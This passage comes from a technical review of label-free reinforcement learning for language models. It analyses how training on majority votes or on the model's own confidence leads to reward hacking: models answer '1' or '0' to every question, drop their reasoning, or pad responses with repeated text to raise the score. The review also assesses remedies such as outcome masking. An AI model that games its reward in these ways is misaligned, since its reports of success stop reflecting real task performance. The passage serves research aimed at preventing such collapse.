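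The output layers of Qwen and Llama models also have no bias term like $b_k$, but a part of $h(x)$ that is the same for every question would have the same effect. An experiment on a much smaller Transformer supports this idea. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, trained it on votes to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. In many runs the network ended up giving the same answer to every input.

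Ding then rebuilt the network so that swapping the two halves of the input always reversed its output. In this design, a change that pushes every question towards the same answer cancels out. The rebuilt network never collapsed, but it did collapse once Ding added a shared bias back. This is good evidence that the collapse requires something that moves all the answers together, although Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

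### Leaving the answer out of the update

The fix is called outcome-masked GRPO, or OM-GRPO. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The policy produces eight rollouts.
2. The program shows the policy its own rollouts two at a time, in both orders, and has it write only a short final answer to the original question. There are 8 × 7 = 56 such comparisons, so the pool now has 64 answers.
3. Each rollout gets a reward equal to the share of the pool that gives the same answer, plus 1 if its own answer is in a readable box.
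4. The program turns these rewards into advantages with the usual GRPO formula.
5. The update applies the advantages to every token except those inside the braces of \boxed{}. The reasoning and the box itself still receive them.

The comparison answers only help to set the rewards, and the policy doesn't train on them.

Suppose that the rollouts for 17 × 6 give 102 four times, 112 three times and the answer 1 once, and that 40 of the 56 comparisons favour 102, 14 favour 112 and two favour 1.

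| Answer | Share of the pool | Advantage | Advantage under the ordinary vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 44/64 | +0.96 | +1.00 |
| 112 | 17/64 | −0.74 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 3/64 | −1.63 | −1.00 |

The graded reward gives the runner-up more than a rare answer, whereas the ordinary vote gives both the same. But neither the graded reward nor the comparisons remove the exploit, because a policy that answers 1 to everything, including the comparisons, still gets the maximum reward of 2 on every rollout. Any protection has to come from the mask, which makes that state harder to reach.

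### What the mask does to training

Removing the mask while keeping the other two parts brought the collapse back. Ye and colleagues also tried partial masks, in which the answer tokens received only some of the effect of the reward:

| Weight of the reward on answer tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 (full mask) | Stable |
| 0.25 | Stable, close to the full mask |
| 0.5 | Gradual decline |
| 0.75 | Rapid collapse |
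| 1 (no mask) | Collapse |

Training also stayed stable when the answer tokens received only the reward for a readable box. The problem therefore occurs only when training reinforces answer tokens for agreement, and it gets worse as that reinforcement gets stronger. These results support the diagnosis better than the proof does.

The benefit to the final scores is smaller. The next table gives the average score over nine tests of mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge. For methods that collapsed, it uses the checkpoint that scored best on labelled validation questions.

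| Model | Before training | Majority vote | OM-GRPO | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0% | 32.6% | 35.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0% | 30.9% | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 41.4% | 43.3% | 43.9% |

The 0.3-point improvement on Llama is too small to mean much. On the two Qwen models, OM-GRPO recovers most of the difference between training with votes and training with gold labels, and it doesn't need labels to find a good stopping point. It also beats Co-rewarding-I on all three models, by between 0.5 and 2 points.

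Removing any one part lowered the average. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it fell by 1.0 point without the mask, 0.9 without the comparisons and 0.6 when an ordinary vote replaced the graded reward. These differences are small, and the mask stands out mainly for its effect later in training.

The comparisons make each step about 57% slower than plain voting, at 59 seconds instead of 38. This is still faster than getting 64 answers from full rollouts, which took 22.7 hours for 300 steps instead of 6.2 and gave a slightly lower average score.

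### The gain in test-time training

Ye and colleagues also trained on the test questions themselves and report that OM-GRPO beat the majority vote by 4.24 points. That figure is for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model that gained most. It also combines two kinds of score: how often a single response is right, and how often at least one of several responses is right (from four to 16, depending on the test). Separating them gives a different picture:

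| Model | Single response, vote → OM-GRPO | At least one right, vote → OM-GRPO | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 38.0% → 41.5% | 47.3% → 52.3% | 4.24 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.2% → 34.2% | 37.0% → 44.0% | 3.99 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.9% → 46.8% | 52.2% → 55.2% | 1.44 points |

Most of the gain comes from keeping the responses varied, which makes it more likely that at least one is correct. The largest model showed no gain when judged on a single answer to each question.

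None of the vote-trained models in this comparison had settled on a uniform answer. Llama's results on AIME 2024 look like the other failure, a drift towards question-specific wrong majorities. It scored 6.67% on single responses and also 6.67% on getting at least one of 16 right, so it solved the same two problems every time and never solved the other 28. With OM-GRPO, it solved seven of the 30 at least once. The mask may therefore also slow this drift, though it can't correct a majority that is already wrong.

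### Whether the reasoning can still lead to a fixed answer

In a second proof, Ye and colleagues argue that the mask prevents the collapse. With no reward applied to the answer tokens, the policy can make its answers agree only by changing its reasoning. They argue that this incurs a large KL penalty, because the penalty grows with the length of the reasoning that has to change.

This holds only if the policy has to change a fixed fraction of its reasoning. It could keep a normal derivation, add "so the answer is 1" at the end and copy the 1 into the box, which changes a handful of tokens however long the derivation is. A response with almost no reasoning, like the collapsed SRT model's output of "espionage" and a boxed answer, would also avoid most of the penalty.

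The paper's example of a good OM-GRPO response shows how open this route is. The model solves the asymptote problem, writes −5/3 on one line, and then boxes −5/3. The mask covers only the boxed −5/3, so the reward still reinforces the first one.

The mask also can't fully isolate the answer tokens, because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, and an update to one can change the other. The proof leaves the answer tokens out of the KL penalty as well, while the training objective in the main text keeps them in. Keeping them in is probably safer, since the penalty then pulls the answers back towards those of the starting model.

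The policy didn't take this route in any of the reported runs. The number of distinct answers stayed high and close to that of the run with gold labels. This is the most relevant check because it would catch a fixed answer whether the model introduced it in the reasoning or in the box. Ye and colleagues also report that a measure of shared reasoning among rollouts for the same question stayed at zero, although this measure might miss a single repeated sentence.

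Other checks suggest that the reasoning got better. An evaluator rated solutions to AIME 2025 problems and found that the reasoning supported the answer in 80% of cases after OM-GRPO and 50% after ordinary voting.

The longest runs were ten passes, or about 580 steps. In these runs, ordinary voting brought the smaller models' accuracy close to zero, while OM-GRPO stayed near the gold-label curve. On Qwen3-14B-Base, validation accuracy under ordinary voting rose from 76.3% to 79.8%, then fell to 75.1%. Under OM-GRPO, it peaked at 80.6% and finished at 80.3%. The 14-billion-parameter model was clearly not giving the same answer to every question, so the mask also helped when the decline was milder than in the smaller models.

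A test on open-ended writing went less smoothly. It rewarded the model for being certain of the answer section rather than for matching a vote. Without the mask, the model soon answered nearly every prompt with three dots. With the mask, the score also dropped at first but then recovered.

One reason the fixed answer might not move into the reasoning is that every response reaches the answer box's same opening brace, so small pushes towards "1" at that point can add up across questions. The sentences before the box vary much more, and a derivation that suddenly ends in an unrelated 1 is presumably rare at the start, so training has little to reinforce. This is conjecture, and a run of several thousand steps with a weaker KL penalty would test it.

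### Why the answer is 1 or 0

In every published example, the model settled on 0 or 1. The SRT model and Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered 1, while the *Co-rewarding* example and the science run in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) boxed 0. Since any fixed answer earns full reward, the choice between them must come from the starting model, the data or chance.

The model does not always learn the most common correct answer, and MATH is a counterexample. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, found that always answering "2" would score 2.69% on its training problems, slightly more than the 2.4% for "1". The gold labels could matter only indirectly, if the model's own output favours the same answers. Small whole numbers are common in both, and about 24% of the gold answers are whole numbers from −10 to 10.

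Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse training on a single question with a reward for agreement. They prove that when little pushes the policy to explore, the model's most probable answer at the start almost always wins. Like the earlier single-question proofs, this result can't directly explain why many questions end up with the same winning answer.

Ding's model covers many questions. While the policy is still unsure about most of them, it amplifies any shared lean towards one answer, whether the lean comes from a slight initial preference or from random sampling. Ding's simulations started with exactly balanced preferences, so the winning answer depended only on chance. If the same were true of language models, repeated runs should sometimes settle on 2, 3 or 5. The four published examples all settled on 1 or 0, which suggests that initial preference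 matters more, but four is a small sample, and researchers may be more likely to publish such striking cases.

There is indirect evidence of a preference for 1. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, tested six open models on arithmetic problems whose correct answers used all ten digits equally often. The models wrote small digits too often. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%. The imbalance was stronger at the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer. Shao and colleagues link it to training text, in which small digits are also more common. Removing a few neurons that favoured particular digits partly corrected the imbalance.

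A model that favours 1 when it is unsure would give "1" a small initial advantage on questions where the votes are scattered. But these results are about digits within longer numbers, in models that had not been trained on votes, so the link to the collapse is a guess. They also don't explain why 0 wins. It may win because models use 0 as a default when a calculation fails or a quantity vanishes, but this is also a guess.

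A direct test would take fairly little compute. Before training, researchers could count how often the model gives each answer across all the training questions, then repeat the run with several random seeds and check whether the model collapses to the answer that was most common at the start. They could also fine-tune the starting model to answer "7" slightly more often. If the collapsed model then answered 7 to everything, that would show that a small initial preference is enough to determine which answer the model collapses to.

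## How soon the collapse comes and what changes the timing

It is still unclear why a model settles on 1 or 0, but there is better evidence about how long it takes to fail. Most of that evidence comes from He and colleagues, who varied the training settings, the size of the training set and the starting model.

### Four settings

Their main run trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Ye and colleagues trained the same model on MATH until it answered "1" to everything. Each step used 64 questions, so one pass through the data took about 270 steps. Each question got eight rollouts at a temperature of 1, and training used no KL penalty. Early in the pass, the model matched or beat one trained on gold labels. Then its accuracy fell on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, while the vote reward kept rising.

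He and colleagues then changed one setting at a time:

| Setting | Values | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.6 to 1.2 | At 0.6 and 0.8, the accuracy of the votes soon became unstable. At 1.2, training stayed stable for longer but peaked lower. |
| Mini-batch size | 1 to 64 questions | At 1, the model collapsed within 20 steps. At 64, training was most stable. |
| KL coefficient | 0 or 0.005 | The penalty delayed the collapse by about 40 steps. |
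| Rollouts per question | 4 to 32 | With 32, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220. With eight or fewer, it lasted the whole pass. |

The mini-batch size is the number of questions the program uses for each update to the model's parameters. At 64, the program makes one update per step, using rollouts from the current policy. At 1, it makes 64 updates from one set of rollouts, so the policy has already changed 63 times before the last update. He et al. attribute the fast collapse to these outdated rewards. But the smaller mini-batch also means 64 times as many updates at the same learning rate, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

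A longer training run that combined the settings that had helped still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through DAPO.

In experiments by He and colleagues, changing the settings while keeping the same model and data moved the collapse from within 20 steps to about 1,000. This doesn't support their conclusion, as worded, that the timing is "determined by model prior rather than engineering choices", where the prior is what the model has learned before this training. No setting they tried removed the collapse altogether, which is what one would expect if the reward is still highest for a constant answer.

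### Conflicting results on the number of rollouts

Bai and colleagues found the opposite, that larger groups of rollouts delayed the decline. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* also reports steadier training on 83 AMC problems as the number of rollouts rises from 16 to 64.

He and colleagues argue that a larger group strengthens the signal in favour of the majority answer. This would help when the leading answer is usually right, and do harm when it isn't. A larger group also makes it easier for a common fallback answer to win on questions where the other answers are scattered. Suppose the policy answers "1" to 5% of rollouts on every question, and that all its other answers to a hard question are different. Then "1" wins outright if it appears at least twice:

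| Rollouts | Chance that "1" appears at least twice |
|---|---|
| 8 | 6% |
| 16 | 19% |
| 32 | 48% |

With 32 rollouts, "1" would win the vote on about half of these questions before any training. On easier questions, where the correct answer has a clear lead, more rollouts would mostly keep that answer ahead. This could explain the disagreement, because Bai and colleagues trained a larger model on the easier MATH problems, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

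### Why step counts are hard to compare

Step counts are hard to compare across runs because a step can involve 16 or 128 questions and one or 64 updates. The run with a mini-batch of 1 collapsed within 20 steps, or 1,280 updates. The most stable run made about 1,000 updates before it collapsed, assuming it kept to one update per step. The two runs therefore lasted for a similar number of updates, although the most stable run went through about 50 times as many questions.

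The size of the training set also affects the timing, because it determines how many times the model has trained on each question. The table shows some of the runs on a common scale.

| Run | Questions per step | Step | Questions drawn | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRT on DAPO, peak accuracy | 16 | 400–600 | 6,400–9,600 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, default settings, nearly all rewards wrong | 64 | 280 | 17,920 | 1.0 |
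| Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, most stable settings, collapse | 64 | about 1,000 | about 64,000 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B on science, collapse | 64 | 500 | 32,000 | 31 |

The SRT model had seen only about half as many questions when its accuracy peaked as Qwen3-1.7B-Base had when it collapsed under the default settings, even though the SRT model had trained for more steps. The events in the table also differ, since accuracy peaks well before every answer is wrong. A full comparison would need the number of rollouts, the learning rate and the number of updates per step, as well as the batch and dataset sizes.

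The same problem affects a comparison of four training sets by He and colleagues. They trained for one pass on each and saw clear reward hacking on the two largest, with about 40,000 and 56,000 questions, but not on MATH or DAPO. At 64 questions per step, one pass over the largest set takes about 875 steps, compared with about 125 for MATH. The larger sets may have led to reward hacking simply because training on them lasted longer.

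### Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to predict how much a starting model would gain from ordinary training with gold labels. They train the model on DAPO with the vote reward and track reward accuracy, the share of rollouts whose vote reward matches the gold-label reward. The Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. The chart in the conference version of their paper gives the figures for seven models. The last two columns are in percentage points on AIME 2024.

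| Model | Collapse step | Gain from gold-label training | Pass@256 minus pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.42 | 6.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.01 | 3.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 3.96 | 30.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 3.96 | 20.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.67 | 60.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.08 | 36.67 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.08 | 56.67 |

The last column shows the usual quick test, which compares how often at least one of 256 responses is right with how often a single response is right, so it needs no training. Its rank correlation with the gold-label gains is 0.85, compared with 0.99 for the collapse step. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orderings are identical. The collapse step is clearly better here, but seven models and 30 exam questions are a small test, and five of the models belong to the Qwen family.

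The token savings are less convincing. To make the measurement faster, He and colleagues reduced the mini-batch size to 1, which cut the total for the seven models from 1,363 steps to 662. They estimate that this takes 1.19 billion tokens, 5.6 times fewer than the 6.66 billion for one pass of gold-label training on each model. But they assume 32 questions per step. With their default of 64, the saving is only 2.8-fold.

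The faster version also seems less accurate. Its collapse steps are 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195. If these are in the same order as the models in the table, the rank correlation falls to 0.86, almost the same as for the quick test. The slower version keeps the correlation of 0.99, but at 64 questions per step it would take about 4.9 billion tokens, nearly three-quarters as many as training on gold labels. Sampling 256 responses to each AIME question would take under 0.4 billion tokens for all seven models, again assuming 7,000 tokens per response.

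He and colleagues define the measure using reward accuracy, which compares each vote reward with the gold reward, so it needs gold labels even though they say it doesn't. Someone without labels could look for the step at which the vote reward approaches 1, but a model that had become consistently right would also reach that point.

The timing of collapse varies between models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on long reasoning traces, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout the run, while Qwen2.5-1.5B's fell to nearly zero by step 200. In the Llama family, fine-tuned and instruction-tuned models lasted longer than the base model, though all of them eventually failed.

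The evidence on model size is inconsistent. He et al. conclude that smaller models last longer, because Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted Qwen3-4B-Base and a 3-billion-parameter Llama variant outlasted the 8-billion-parameter version by about 40 steps. But in the table, the larger model lasts longer in both the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Their results for specialised maths models also conflict. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was more stable than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B in one comparison, but in the table it collapses 61 steps earlier.

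### Falling accuracy or a uniform answer

He and colleagues show directly that accuracy falls while agreement rises, but they print no responses from a collapsed vote-trained model and don't count its distinct answers. Their convergence theorem treats each question separately, so it doesn't show whether the model converges on the same answer across questions. In the main run, the vote reward had risen to only about a half by the end of the first pass, so the rollouts still disagreed on many questions even though accuracy was already falling.

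The Model Collapse Step gives stronger indirect evidence of a uniform answer. With 64 questions and eight rollouts per question, each step has 512 rewards. If the majority is right on even one question, all eight of that question's rewards are right, which is 1.6% of the total. A reward accuracy below 1% therefore means the vote was wrong on all 64 questions.

Five of the seven models reached this point before finishing their first pass through DAPO, so they were failing on questions they had not seen before. A model that still used the question would be expected to get at least one of 64 right. Some of these models had also reached a vote reward of 1. Giving the same answer to every question would explain this well, especially since Ye and colleagues found that pattern when they counted Qwen3-1.7B-Base's answers. Unreadable answers could also explain it if the program counted missing answers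 as matching each other.

The 1% threshold is poorly suited to detecting a policy that gives every question the same answer. If the policy always answers 1, and 1 is correct for 3% of the questions, reward accuracy averages 3%. It falls below 1% only when a batch contains no question whose answer is 1, which has a chance of about 14% with 64 questions per batch. Accuracy would usually fall below the threshold within several steps, but the timing would depend partly on luck.

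### Small training sets

The SRT model had trained on 30 exam questions without collapsing, and He and colleagues tested how far this result extends. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps of 32 questions each, so every run drew 19,200 questions, counting repeats.

| Questions in the set | Passes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Collapse |
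| 2,048 | 9.4 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

The results held across three random seeds for each of the three smallest sizes. With 32 questions, the rollouts soon agreed almost completely, but many of the shared answers were right.

These results help explain why the SRT models didn't collapse on the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 questions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base did collapse within a similar amount of training on random subsets of 2,048 and 8,192 questions, which suggests that the easiest third prevented collapse because its questions were easy, not because there were fewer of them. However, the SRT models were larger, so model size may also explain some of the difference.

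He et al. suggest that a model can fit a few questions with local changes, while a large set forces it to change its behaviour everywhere. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model reached 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512. But the SRT researchers had offered another explanation, that the rollouts become unanimous early and the advantages disappear. This would also make the model move less, so the divergence fits both explanations.

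They also trained on 40 AMC problems, using 40 questions per step. Accuracy rose on those problems and on AIME 2024 and did not collapse. In a run on the whole of DAPO with the same batch size, accuracy rose and then fell.

A harsher experiment used questions on which the vote was wrong from the start. He et al. sampled 64 responses to each DAPO question, kept the questions whose majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes, and trained on 32 of those questions. One or two of the 32 votes happened to be right in a few early steps, because training used only eight rollouts per question, but none were right after 100 steps. The vote reward still rose towards 1, so the model's responses were converging on wrong answers, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved.

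This experiment separates the two failures more clearly than any other in the paper. The model answered its training questions wrong but could still solve others, so it can't have been giving one fixed answer everywhere. But the result doesn't show that wrong votes teach good reasoning, because the gains might come from better formatting or from habits that almost any reward would strengthen. A run with random rewards would help rule this out.

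### A small set that ended at zero

The November 2026 study seems to contradict the finding that small sets are safe. In it, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 for 240 passes. The vote share rose towards 1, but the votes were almost never right, and accuracy fell to zero. The model failed on this set under all four methods in the study, including ordinary majority vote and Co-rewarding-I.

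The contradiction arises mostly because the studies tested on different questions. The AIME 2025 score comes from the same 30 questions the model trained on. In the experiment with 32 wrong majorities, the model would also have scored about zero on its training questions. He and colleagues called that run safe because they tested it on other exams, and the November study reports no such test of its collapsed model.

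The model also started with an accuracy of only 0.8%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which started at 0.3%, collapsed on AIME 2025 too, while the three models that started above 2% did not collapse under the ordinary vote. When a model almost never finds the right answer, the vote has very few correct answers to reinforce.

Several of the study's settings may have hastened the collapse. The study used 32 rollouts per question for the vote, a temperature of 0.8 and mini-batches of four. He et al. had found that more rollouts, lower temperatures and smaller mini-batches all brought the collapse sooner. However, the study's learning rate was only half of theirs.

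The researchers don't report whether the final answers were the same across questions, and vote share and accuracy alone can't show it. They attribute the failure to training that reinforced wrong majorities, which is closer to wrong answers specific to each question than to one answer repeated across them. Listing the 30 final answers would have shown which occurred.

Another result in the same study looks more like a collapse to a uniform answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct also trained on 1,351 multiple-choice mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, and its accuracy fell from 39.5% to 10.9% under the ordinary vote and 10.8% under Co-rewarding-I. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a model that chose the same letter every time would score about the same. Random guessing would also give a similar score, but it would earn a poor vote reward. The study reports no letter counts, so this explanation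 is also a guess.

A small training set can also produce a much milder outcome. Yang, Xia and colleagues (*From the Inside Out*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 with the vote reward. The vote share quickly rose to its limit, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125 without falling to zero. The model finished at 22.1%, up from 7.5%.

One proposed remedy reduces the updates on questions whose rollouts give very few distinct answers. This could slow the last stage of a collapse. But it counts distinct answers within each question, not across questions, so a policy that answers 1 to every question would still match every pseudo-label.

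### Very short answers and repeated text

Some rewards use a model's confidence in its own text instead of agreement between rollouts. They also fail, but how they fail usually depends on the formula. In the table, $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token at position $t$, $y_t$ is the token it writes, and $n$ is the length of the response.

| Reward | Formula | What went wrong |
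|---|---|---|
| Probability | $\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t(y_t)$ | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \log p_t(y_t)$ | Repeated text |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} H(p_t)$ | Repeated text |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, p_t)$ | Gradual decline |

The probability reward is the product of the response's token probabilities, each of which is at most 1. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of five tokens scores 0.59 and one of 50 tokens scores 0.005. The model can therefore raise its reward by leaving out the reasoning.

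Averaging over the length removes this direct penalty but lets the model raise its score with predictable padding. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each. Its average log-probability is −0.105. If the model then repeats a phrase for another 400 tokens, each with a probability of 0.999, the average rises to −0.022. The padding does not help solve the problem, but its predictable tokens outweigh the uncertain ones in the average. Token-level entropy works in much the same way, because $H(p_t)$, the uncertainty about the next token, is close to zero during a repetition.

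Self-certainty measures how far each $p_t$ is from $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. In the experiments by He and colleagues, it declined about as slowly as the majority vote, and changing the number of rollouts made little difference. In the science study, however, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed early, so self-certainty isn't reliably safe.

The majority vote has neither of these weaknesses, because the answer extractor ignores the text outside the box. By contrast, a model can exploit a confidence reward even when none of its rollouts agree.

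### Evidence from programming tasks

Majority voting is harder to apply to code, because two correct programs can look completely different. For this reason, Jin, Zhao and colleagues left it out of *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) and tested four confidence rewards. Their results show how quickly these label-free rewards fail on code, but not whether majority voting would lead to a uniform answer.

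One study trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. By step 100, just before the end of the first pass, the average response had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, depending on the reward. With rewards from real software tests, it was still about 5,300 tokens. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the model trained on self-certainty peaked at 15.2% around step 50 and fell to 9.3% by step 200.

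All four rewards were averages over the length of the response, but averaging didn't prevent very short answers here, although He et al. had suggested that it probably would. This may be because the model reasons at length before writing a program, and the next word is often uncertain in the reasoning but more predictable in the program. Cutting the reasoning would then raise the average. Words associated with reasoning became less than half as frequent during training, which is consistent with this explanation.

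Jin and colleagues also report the opposite failure, in which responses grow nearly to the 8,192-token limit. This happened with 16 rollouts under three of the rewards, while runs with eight or 12 rollouts ended in short responses. But the main experiment also uses 16 rollouts by default, and there they say all the rewards shortened the responses. Because these descriptions conflict, they don't establish that the number of rollouts determines whether responses grow or shrink.

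Their other tests partly agree with those on mathematics:

- **More updates per step:** Using each set of rollouts three times brought the self-certainty model down to 9.2% by step 103, about the same score that the ordinary run reached by step 200.
- **A KL penalty:** A coefficient of 0.005 slowed the decline under self-certainty but did not stop it.
- **Temperature:** Under all four rewards, models trained at a temperature of 1.2 finished below those trained at 0.8. He and colleagues had found that 1.2 delayed the collapse for most confidence rewards in mathematics.

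The damage can persist after the reward that caused it is replaced. Jin and colleagues took copies of the self-certainty model from different points in training and trained each for another 40 steps with real software tests. The copy from step 50 reached 15.1%, close to the 15.4% of a model trained on tests from the start. The copies from steps 80 and 105 reached only 12.5% and 12.0%. With two of the other rewards, however, later copies recovered almost as well as earlier ones.

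Training on the 279 test problems themselves also made the responses much shorter, but at around step 70 instead of almost immediately. The paper describes this as a slower decline. However, the step count doesn't match the stated settings. Three passes over 279 problems, at 64 problems per step, would take about 13 steps, while the paper's curves run to step 136. Without knowing which setting differed, one can't tell how many times the model had seen each problem before it failed.

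Majority voting is possible for code if the vote compares what the candidate programs do instead of how they are written. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) describes a method that runs a problem's candidates on the same inputs and rewards those whose outputs agree. To limit the harm from a wrong consensus, the update only suppresses the candidates that agree least and does not directly reinforce the rest.

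A constant answer can also win this kind of vote. If every candidate program prints 0 regardless of its input, the consensus is perfect. Running the programs shows whether their outputs agree, but without a known correct output, it can't show that they solve the problem.

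## A run in which wrong votes cancelled out

Most of the runs that collapsed had improved first, when many of their votes were already wrong. Wilson and colleagues give the best explanation so far of why wrong votes can do so little harm. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of questions, once with vote rewards and once with gold labels. The starting model's majority answer was right on only about a third of the questions, yet the two rewards pushed the model in nearly the same direction.

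The convergence proofs treat each question separately, but Wilson and colleagues look at the whole batch because the program adds up the updates from all its questions before changing the model. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, more than 99% of the change in the model's output on a question came from the other questions' updates. The main run's first batch had 256 questions, including 76 on which the majority was wrong but at least one rollout was right. The researchers estimate that the update from the votes still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76.

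### Adding up the pushes

An update is a list of changes to the model's parameters, so it has a size and a direction. Suppose a model has only two parameters. Moving right improves its reasoning, and moving up or down changes something unrelated. Each correct label pushes the model one unit to the right. In a batch of 100 questions, 40 have wrong labels, and each of these pushes the model one unit up or down.

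| Wrong labels push | Total for 100 questions | Angle from gold | Total for 400 questions | Angle from gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half up, half down | (60, 0) | 0° | (240, 0) | 0° |
| Up or down at random | (60, about ±6) | 6° | (240, about ±13) | 3° |
| All up | (60, 40) | 34° | (240, 160) | 34° |

The share of wrong labels is the same in every row. Random errors mostly cancel, and they matter less as the batch grows. Errors that push in the same direction add up as fast as the correct labels do, so a larger batch doesn't reduce their relative effect.

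Wilson and colleagues split the vote's update in the same way:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

Here $G_{\text{vote}}$ and $G_{\text{gold}}$ are the batch updates under the two rewards, and $E_\perp$ is the part of $G_{\text{vote}}$ perpendicular to $G_{\text{gold}}$. The **shrinkage** $\beta$ is the fraction of the gold update missing from the vote update. The **misdirection** $R_\perp = \lVert E_\perp\rVert / \lVert G_{\text{gold}}\rVert$ is the size of the perpendicular part relative to the gold update. Both are 0.4 in the last row of the table. Shrinkage works much like a lower learning rate, while misdirection changes the model in a direction that the gold update does not.

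Their Proposition 2 gives the size of the misdirection:

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

- $B$ is the number of questions in the batch.
- $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of them with a wrong majority.
- $s_e$ is the typical size of the sideways error from one wrong label.
- $s_g$ is the typical size of one question's gold-label update.
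- $\rho_e$ is the error coherence, the average alignment between the sideways errors of different questions. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.
- $\rho_g$ is the same average for the gold-label updates.

For example, suppose half the votes are wrong, $s_e = s_g$ and $\rho_g = 0.02$. The misdirection is then:

| Error coherence $\rho_e$ | 16 questions | 256 questions | 1,024 questions | Limit for huge batches |
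|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 1.55 | 1.58 |

With no coherence, a large enough batch removes the misdirection whatever the error rate. Otherwise it levels off at $\varepsilon (s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$.

Sampling more rollouts per question doesn't cancel out errors the way adding questions can. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates errors due to an unlucky sample from those due to the policy favouring a wrong answer. If a question has two possible answers and each rollout is right 40% of the time, going from 15 rollouts to 63 raises the chance of a wrong vote from 79% to about 95%.

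### How closely the updates agreed

Wilson and colleagues compared the rewards on identical responses by computing the update each response would cause and reweighting those updates under each reward. They measured agreement between two updates by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

Even two gold-label updates have a cosine well below 1 if they come from different questions, because much of each update is specific to its questions. The researchers therefore split the questions into two halves and corrected for this noise:

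$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

$X$ is the cosine between the vote's update on one half and the gold update on the other. $Y$ compares gold with gold across the halves, and $Z$ compares vote with vote. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, $X$ is 0.360, $Y$ is 0.371 and $Z$ is 0.352, so the corrected cosine is about 1. These are the results before training:

| Model | Gold with gold | Vote with gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
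|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

Estimates above 1 come from sampling error. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average alignment between gold updates was 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The average alignment between the vote's errors was 0.0004 and 0.0002, respectively, about the same as with a completely random reward.

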